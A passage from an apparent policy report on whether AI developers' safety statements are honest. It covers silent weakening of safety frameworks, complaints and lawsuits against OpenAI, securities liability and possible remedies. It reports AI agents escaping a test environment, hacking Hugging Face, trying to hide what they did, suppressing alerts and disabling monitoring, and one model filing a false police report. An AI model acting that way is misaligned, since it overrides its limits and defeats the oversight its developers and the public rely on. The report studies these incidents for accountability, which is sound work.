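Zhu found 86 material changes in Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to 3.0. Anthropic's explanation of the revision fully identified 28 of them, partly identified 31 and didn't mention 27. The strict rate, which counts every change that wasn't fully identified, is therefore 67%, and the lenient rate, which counts only those that weren't mentioned, is 31%. In more than 14,000 words, Anthropic gave detailed reasons for dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, but didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

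Developers published some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. Across those eight, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI made the other four and explained none of them, so Zhu left them out of both rates.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, and the new and strengthened ones together slightly outnumbered those that became weaker. These counts don't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because they give a promise to stop development the same weight as a promise to update a web page.

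The table covers the eight revisions that developers explained.

| Kind of change | Number | Fully identified | Partly identified | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 36% | 34% | 30% |

On the strict count, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Almost all of that difference comes from changes that developers partly identified. They left out 33% of weakenings entirely, compared with 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings less clearly.

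One of Google DeepMind's thresholds applied to a model that could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate in 2020–2024. The next version dropped the "2x" figure and replaced the dates with "historical rates", although the company's announcement said that it had sharpened its definitions of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI made it optional to keep enabling outside research and government access, which it had previously committed to do, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

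The omissions may be unintentional, as people who write changelogs may describe the new measures they worked on and forget the sentences that were removed. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but some of these contained only two or four strengthened commitments, so one or two different coding decisions could have reversed the result for a single company.

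The coding is the study's main weakness. Zhu was the only human coder and had also written the rules. Claude, a language model made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding, and Zhu then examined the uncertain and disputed cases. When two other versions of Claude recoded a sample of 50, they agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement on whether an explanation had identified a change fully or only partly was much lower, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. These disagreements changed the overall result only modestly. The two versions' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, and Zhu's was 58%.

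The rates also depend on what is counted. Zhu also counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had fully identified any change in it. Counted this way, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Any summary shorter than the original leaves something out, and we don't know whether these figures are high, because nobody has measured the same thing for, say, airlines' safety manuals.

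A marked-up copy that shows every edit avoids this problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu checked one of these five revisions in detail. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the accompanying written explanations did not fully identify two of them.

### Whether the evidence supports the claims

Even a specific claim that never changes may go beyond its evidence. To conclude from a score of 31 that the model offers novices no meaningful help, Larkfield needs a reason to think that 50 is the right threshold and that its questions resemble the real task. Readers can't assess that reasoning unless the card explains it.

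In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their conclusions. He wrote that models often did well on tests related to biological weapons or hacking, and that the companies usually didn't explain why such results still indicated safety. This was one critic's judgment, and he didn't use a scoring system that others could repeat.

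The Transparency Index supports part of the criticism. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how many of the answers were in the training data. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards built into the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests related to chemical and biological weapons, so that readers have enough detail to judge them. The proposal suggests that current reports often lack this detail.

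Some companies have published unfavorable conclusions even though no penalty forced them to. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that developers always hide bad results. However, these companies could still release their models, so the admission cost them much less than the $100 million delay in Larkfield's case.

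Researchers have also tried to find out whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models, to report on safety, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises.

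The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require them to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, because the details could help thieves. Apple had only five months to act, and some of the other companies hardly develop models. It's also unclear whether the commitments led to the high scores, because Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies would have done the same anyway.

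The public can therefore confirm that the companies kept about half of their promises to the White House. The companies could easily have raised that figure by publishing a short progress report, which Wang and colleagues recommend for future commitments.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Unlike the White House commitments, New York City's Local Law 144 is binding, but the city has enforced it weakly. Since July 2023 the law has applied to employers that use automated tools to choose or score job applicants. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for racial and sex bias, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

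For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, and employers decide for themselves whether they do. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use such a tool at all, so the researchers couldn't tell how many employers had failed to comply.

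For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. New York City keeps no central collection, and some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared and can't be checked in hindsight.

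The published results may be too reassuring. Each audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8, but audits often lack data on applicants who didn't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women didn't state their sex and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

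Employers with bad results may also have chosen not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the highest fine for a full year at $547,500 and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. No safe harbor protects an employer if its published audit helps someone sue. Larkfield had a similar reason to hide the 58, but an employer can also decide that the law doesn't cover its software.

In December 2025 the New York state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The city mostly waited for complaints, but when the auditors phoned its hotline about hiring software, operators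 misdirected 75% of the calls. The city agency has agreed to make most of the comptroller's recommended changes.

Weak enforcement and the law's narrow scope are both plausible reasons for the missing audits. The city didn't test the effect of enforcement by properly enforcing the law for a random half of employers, as researchers did with the audit rules in Gujarat. If more audits appear now that the city has promised to be stricter, that will be better evidence that weak enforcement was a cause than the low counts so far.

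### After California's law took effect

These surveys show where developers' safety documents are incomplete or vague, but none of them can show why. To learn whether weak penalties are a cause, researchers need to see what happens when the penalties change.

California made such a change when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Transparency Index came out a month earlier, and Chae and colleagues collected their model cards on 11 January, so we can learn little about the law's effect from either.

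In Zhu's data, the strict silent rate was 60% in the three explained revisions from before 2026 and 67% in the five from 2026. The lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. Across all twelve revisions, the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. These figures show no sign that developers became more open about their revisions, but there are too few revisions to detect a modest improvement. The two groups also include different companies, with OpenAI only in the earlier one and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one.

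The strict rate may also be the wrong measure of the law's effect. California requires large developers to justify a material change but not to list every commitment it affects, so a company could fully comply and still have a high silent rate. However, xAI published no explanation for its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes, including 24 weakenings. Whether the law required an explanation depends partly on what counts as a material change to a framework, which the law doesn't define.

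The law seems to have led to new documents. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the wording of the California statute. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site where it publishes the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against the earlier texts.

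## Complaints, lawsuits and a share offering: safety statements tested after the fact

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under that law, so the accusations have no legal force of their own. They are still useful because each compares a written promise with what the company later did.

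### A promise with two readings

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ranks its models by danger. A model at that level might help someone do serious damage by hacking. The framework requires special safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

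OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. OpenAI had explained in that report that a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its own experts agreed.

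The two readings of the promise require different evidence. If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI's own classification establishes that they were required, and an investigator only has to find out whether they were in place. If, as OpenAI reads it, the model must also have long-range autonomy, the investigator has to measure that too. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to do so and is still developing better tests. An outsider could therefore hardly ever prove that the company had broken the promise as OpenAI reads it.

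Larkfield could defend itself in the same way. If someone discovered the figure of 58, it could reply that its threshold of 50 had always applied only to the model without web search, and that it should have made this clearer.

An ambiguous framework can also help a developer under SB 53's ban on false statements. If a developer said it had followed its framework, the good-faith exception would protect that statement as long as the developer's reading of the framework was sincere and reasonable. The exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a court that rejected OpenAI's reading could still find a breach of that duty. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write them clearly.

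Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had described the changes to SB 1047, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks on its own. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

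The timing matters because a developer that explains a rule in the same document as the result can choose the explanation that suits the result, though this doesn't show that OpenAI did so. People who write internal policies don't word them as precisely as contract lawyers would, and the narrower reading isn't absurd, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is easier to control.

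The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Missing risk tiers

The second complaint concerns a more precise promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, it would place the model in one of three tiers, each with its own precautions.

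OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for these models gave no tiers and had no sections for the four risks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had tested the models under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that framework remains the basis of its safety work, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. Public concern about that risk had grown in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its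 models had broken out of a test environment.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and if so, it might have kept its promise to assess its models. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, so keeping every tier private could violate that requirement. OpenAI could argue that its published cybersecurity results adequately summarized that risk, but it would be harder to argue this for loss of control.

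A reader can resolve most of this dispute by checking whether a system card contains a tier, without measuring the model's abilities, much as researchers could check which clinical trials had no posted results. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise and leaving something out, so it also doesn't depend on finding a false statement.

If the attorney general brought a case and a court counted one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting all 12 missing tiers separately would raise it to $12 million, or about two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

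The two complaints show that companies have an incentive to keep their promises vague. OpenAI had a plausible defense under the vaguer promise, while its critics had a simpler case when the promise was more precise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that SB 53 lets companies choose whatever rules they like as long as they then follow them. Penalties for broken promises could therefore make frameworks less informative unless officials also required a minimum level of detail.

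Having two frameworks can also cause confusion. A developer can make its legally binding promises in one document, run its tests under another, and describe the second when asked about the first. A company regulated by California, New York and the EU might have good reasons to keep one document for its engineers and another for regulators, but readers then need to know which promises apply to a given model.

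### Why the Hugging Face hack fell outside SB 53

The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 led to much more serious legal trouble than either complaint did. During an internal evaluation, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks independently) escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and then hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Without an injury or death, the hack could probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done, but the state would still have had to connect a hack of one website to the risk of a catastrophe.

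OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, which is some evidence that a developer can be candid when the law doesn't require it. The evidence is limited because Hugging Face had found the attack first and told OpenAI about it, so OpenAI could choose how the news came out but probably couldn't have kept it secret.

A hack that a developer doesn't have to report can still show that an earlier statement was false. If OpenAI had assured people that its test environments would prevent a catastrophic loss of control, the state could examine whether that assurance violated SB 53's ban on misleading statements, even though the hack hurt nobody. The state would have to show that the assurance concerned catastrophic risk rather than ordinary computer security.

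Several state attorneys general wrote in a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment really was isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and issued a subpoena for evidence. The Federal Trade Commission has also been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the dangers their technology poses to consumers' digital security, according to Guardian reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

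### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins by attacking OpenAI's safety statements. According to the state, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage.

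The state alleges that these assurances were misleading. It says hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only days later. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed some of its usual safeguards during experiments and failed to follow its own internal policies. It says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

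Some of the assurances would be easier to disprove than others. "Appropriate safeguards" could describe almost anything, and a court might dismiss the phrase as puffery. "Constant oversight" is more specific, so a company that doesn't notice a two-day attack by its own agents will struggle to show that it kept that promise. OpenAI could answer that the oversight existed but was poor, because the people or software watching missed the signs. The result may depend on the exact words OpenAI used and what its staff knew at the time.

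The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Stanciuc (2026) also reports only those two grounds in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. This doesn't completely rule out SB 53, because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes.

The older laws have some advantages for the state. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can challenge a deceptive statement without showing that the statement concerned a catastrophe. A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community, so that claim depends on how dangerous OpenAI's testing was. Bonta could win it without any court deciding whether OpenAI had misled the public. Such a win would give other developers reason to contain their agents better, but very little guidance on how candid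 their model cards need to be.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices, make it give up profits from the conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $200,000. They would exceed SB 53's cap for a single violation only after 400 violations, and would reach the $450 million needed to deter Larkfield after 180,000. A count that high isn't impossible, since the penalties upheld on appeal in the pelvic mesh case must have covered at least 120,000 violations. The total would depend heavily on whether the court counted each customer who saw a misleading assurance or each web page that carried one.

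OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. He said most cases had been low in severity, with little or no impact. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the claim about misleading assurances, since other companies' accidents don't make OpenAI's statements about its own oversight true.

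The two sides also dispute how open OpenAI was during the investigation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the state's inquiries. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. The allegation may be exaggerated and the dispute an ordinary disagreement over how much a subpoena requires, but if the allegation is true, even an authority with legal powers can struggle to obtain the records that would show whether a safety statement was false.

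Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone notes that Bonta used both in the complaint. Bonta also cited nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to support his claim that the company knew of the danger.

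Lawyers who expect a chilling effect worry that an AI company's legal team could read the complaint and conclude that OpenAI should have published less. But the case also relies on OpenAI's reassurances, and the state's deception claim would be weaker without them. A cautious company could respond by cutting reassurances, which would do readers little harm, or by cutting admissions, which would leave them worse off.

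By 17 November neither the Guardian nor the BBC had reported a ruling or a response from OpenAI in court, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Other states and civil groups

Florida had sued OpenAI more than five months earlier, over ChatGPT rather than escaped agents. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence, but falsely assured users that it was safe and played down its errors. The state also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children without meaningful parental oversight.

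Florida is suing under its law against deceptive trade practices and also brings claims for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint contains ten counts and the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the filing that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

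The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The state is trying to use general law to create a personal risk similar to the one California removed from SB 1047, although Altman would face a civil judgment, not prison. Executives may care more about that risk than about a fine their company can easily pay, unless the company agrees to cover their losses.

On 14 October eight more states announced lawsuits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults, for example through dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states filed separately but share the same lawyers, and that large passages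 of their complaints are identical. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be.

States have sued more often over claims about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, which SB 53 rarely covers, than over claims about bioweapons or loss of control. In the teenage cases, states can identify victims, and juries can understand the victims' injuries without learning how to evaluate a language model.

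Four civil groups brought a broader case on 12 November, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents in which models allegedly acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These opening allegations mainly concern what the models did, and only indirectly what the companies had said about them.

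The groups are asking for a court order, not money, but like other private plaintiffs they must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. The companies may well dispute whether these groups did so. If the case survives that challenge, OpenAI won't be able to argue that the plaintiffs singled it out.

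Another nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under California's computer crime law. The suit is about unauthorized access, so it could succeed even if all of OpenAI's safety statements were true. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed a registration statement in October 2026. Safety claims in such a document can expose the company to action by regulators and to nearly strict liability to investors under Section 11. Section 11 liability begins only once the registration statement has taken effect and investors have bought shares, not when the document is filed.

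Section 11 can deter much more than SB 53, but how much depends on how far the share price falls. Suppose Larkfield sells 50 million shares at $40, and its prospectus states that no test score exceeded 50. If someone reveals the score of 58 and the shares fall to $30, investors could claim up to $500 million, slightly more than the fine needed in the main example. If the shares fall only to $39, the maximum is $50 million. Larkfield can reduce either sum by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

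The law therefore protects people who bought the shares, to the extent that the false statement affects the share price. A hospital that relied on the same statement cannot sue under Section 11, and neither can people the model endangers. Investors must sue within three years of the offering, so the company may owe nothing under Section 11 for a danger that emerges after that, although later reports to investors can create new liability.

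A prospectus also contains a long list of warnings, and critics of Anthropic's prospectus say that such warnings bind nobody. They are right that telling investors a model might cause a catastrophe doesn't commit a company to test for that danger or delay a release because of it. The warning mainly protects the company, since investors will find it harder to complain later that they weren't warned.

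But warnings can still mislead. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let investors pursue a case against Facebook over warnings that outsiders might misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew this had happened. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it warned that its models might escape a test environment when they already had. Investor liability can therefore force a company to admit a past incident, but not to promise to prevent another.

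California could also apply SB 53's ban to a false statement about catastrophic risk in a prospectus, but most of the deterrence would probably come from shareholders.

### What the first cases can't yet tell us

The reports on these cases up to mid-November 2026 mention no penalty under SB 53. None of the cases involves a fine from the EU's AI Office either, and the European Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model providers only since August. California refuses to discuss investigations, so outsiders may not know about every SB 53 inquiry.

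The lack of penalties so far is weak evidence of how strict California will be. Even if each credible complaint had a 50% chance of leading to a penalty, there would be a 25% chance that two complaints led to none. Cases also take years. Facebook paid its $5 billion penalty eight years after its first privacy settlement, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

The cases are also a poor sample of false safety statements. People noticed the missing tiers because the system cards were public, and they questioned the claims about secure testing because another company detected the attack. If a developer hid a bad test result as Larkfield did, there might be no public document to compare with the card and no victim to complain. OpenAI appears in nearly all the cases, but it is among the most closely watched AI companies, so we can't conclude that its statements are less accurate than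 its rivals'.

It's also too early to say whether the cases have made anyone more candid. OpenAI published its more precise framework three months after the first Midas complaint, but it was also preparing for laws in several places, so the complaint may not have been the reason. Its next framework may be better evidence. If OpenAI keeps the tiers and starts publishing them, the criticism may have worked, but the company may have learned to promise less if it deletes them, which SB 53 allows.

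## Ways to attach consequences, and the evidence for each

Legislators can change the rules before these cases end. In the Larkfield model, lying is profitable when (1 − d)(G − p(F + R)) > dC, where G is the cost of honesty, d is the chance that review catches a lie, C is the extra cost if it does, p is the chance of later exposure, F is the fine and R is the lost reputation. Eight remedies, most of them already tried in other industries, would each change at least one of these terms.

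### Larger fines

The simplest change is to raise the fine, F. In the main example, Larkfield had to expect a fine of $450 million, and California's cap is $1 million. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, scales with the size of the company but not with the danger of the model. At 3%, a developer would need $15 billion in annual revenue to face a $450 million fine, while a start-up with $500 million in revenue and an equally dangerous model would face about $15 million. A legislature could instead set the fine at several times what the developer gained by releasing early, though a court would have to estimate that gain.

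There is little evidence that size alone deters, and Volkswagen's engineers cheated despite the threat of enormous fines.

The usual objection is that large fines also frighten honest developers, and that a good-faith exception to reassure them would give liars an excuse too. A legislature could reduce that problem by limiting the exception to developers that had kept complete test logs. Those logs would make it easy for an honest company to show why its statement was reasonable.

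No exception solves the problem of deliberate ignorance. Once the fine passed $450 million, Larkfield stopped running the test.

### An executive's signature

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Most had to do so by 14 August 2002. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movements in share prices or trading, either for companies whose executives signed or for those whose executives didn't. This may be because investors already knew which accounts to distrust.

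Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found in 2006 that the shares of large banking companies rose slightly when their executives signed sworn statements. Outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans, so they may learn more from a sworn statement. AI developers are at least as opaque as banks, which is a modest reason to expect more from certifying AI safety statements.

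Share prices can show whether investors learned something, but not whether executives became more careful. Later in 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made certification permanent, and Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that companies then reported earnings more conservatively. But Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that managers who manipulated their accounts less after the Act relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach earnings targets. The Act changed many rules at once, so neither result can be attributed to certification alone. The second result points to a similar risk in AI, because a developer afraid to misreport a test could still redesign it to get the result it wants.

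An executive could certify that the model card for an AI release reports every run of the tests the safety framework requires. A personal penalty adds a loss to F that the company's profits don't offset. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) records a university institute's proposal that executives face personal consequences for malfeasance.

The paper trail that signing creates may matter more than the penalty. Executives who must sign usually ask their subordinates to sign for their own parts first. At Larkfield, the engineer who ran the test with web search would have to state in writing that no other run existed, or report the 58. This makes it harder for a company to issue a false statement without anyone in it outright lying.

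Executives might respond by making sure they never hear bad news, so Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to certify that they have set up procedures to bring important information to them. The criminal threat has been weaker in practice than in the statute. A knowingly false certificate can bring up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if it is wilful. But a jury acquitted the first chief executive charged under the provision, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, even though his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

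### A duty to correct

Under SB 53, Larkfield can apparently leave its March card online after the university team gets a score of 62. A duty to correct would require Larkfield to publish the new result within a fixed time, say 15 days, mark what had changed and keep the old version available. For safety frameworks, the equivalent would be to publish a marked-up copy showing every edit, which software can produce in seconds. In Zhu's study, developers' explanations left out 30% of material changes entirely, and a marked-up copy would have revealed them.

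This remedy mainly deals with honest estimates that turn out to be wrong, which fines for lying can't address. It also provides a second chance to catch liars, which raises p.

The penalty should grow the longer a false statement goes uncorrected, just as investors' damages grow the longer managers hide bad news. New York already has a daily charge for false ownership details. It could extend that charge, at a much higher rate, to a false claim about a virus test.

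A voluntary example shows that corrections can be clear. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both reviews, with an appendix listing the differences, and promised another review if changes in the final text affected its opinions.

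Developers will object that a correction looks like an admission of fault, and that a duty to correct would discourage further testing. American courts generally don't let an injured person use a later repair as proof of negligence, because owners might otherwise leave the danger in place. A law could protect prompt corrections of model cards in the same way, while leaving the original test logs available as evidence.

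### A scheduled look-back

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, points out that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A scheduled look-back check would make enforcement depend less on luck, and so raise p.

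Six months after a release, an authority could repeat the tests on a preserved copy of the model, first with the original settings and then with the best methods then available. The first run would show whether the developer reported its result truthfully, and the second would show how good its estimate was. A false report should lead to a fine, but a poor estimate should lead only to a correction, which answers the objection that developers would be fined for other people's later discoveries.

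But repeating the original test wouldn't expose Larkfield's lie, because the model would again score about 31 without web search. The authority would also need either the logs or a public register, like the one for clinical trials, where Larkfield had listed its planned tests before running them.

The direction of the errors across many cards would also be informative. Suppose a look-back found that 20 of a developer's risk estimates were wrong, and that 16 of them had made the model look safer than it was. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least 16 of the 20 would fall on that side about 0.6% of the time. The real evidence would be weaker, because one bad method can cause several errors.

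Outside researchers could help check developers' claims, but they have less reason to do so if they fear a lawsuit or a closed account. NTIA reported that a number of commenters wanted a safe harbor for researchers who evaluate AI systems in good faith, while some doubted that developers should have a safe harbor for harm their systems cause.

Look-backs need incident reports too, and several current proposals would supply more of them. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout development. These requests would widen the law's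 coverage, not increase its fines. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

### Evaluators the developer neither chooses nor pays

Independent evaluators raise d, which the earlier calculations suggest has the largest effect of any term. The Gujarat experiment remains the best evidence that auditors report more truthfully when someone other than the firm they audit assigns and pays them, though the researchers changed several rules at once.

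In autumn 2026 two leading developers gave outsiders much more access than before. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and listed holding no shares in the company as one condition of independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR took no payment for its first assessment under closer access, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

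That assessment shows what such access can achieve. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been literally accurate, so a ban on false statements would probably not have covered it, but an evaluator with both versions could see that the public one expressed more certainty.

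Readers can't check METR's work nearly as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know when they are relying on evidence they can't see.

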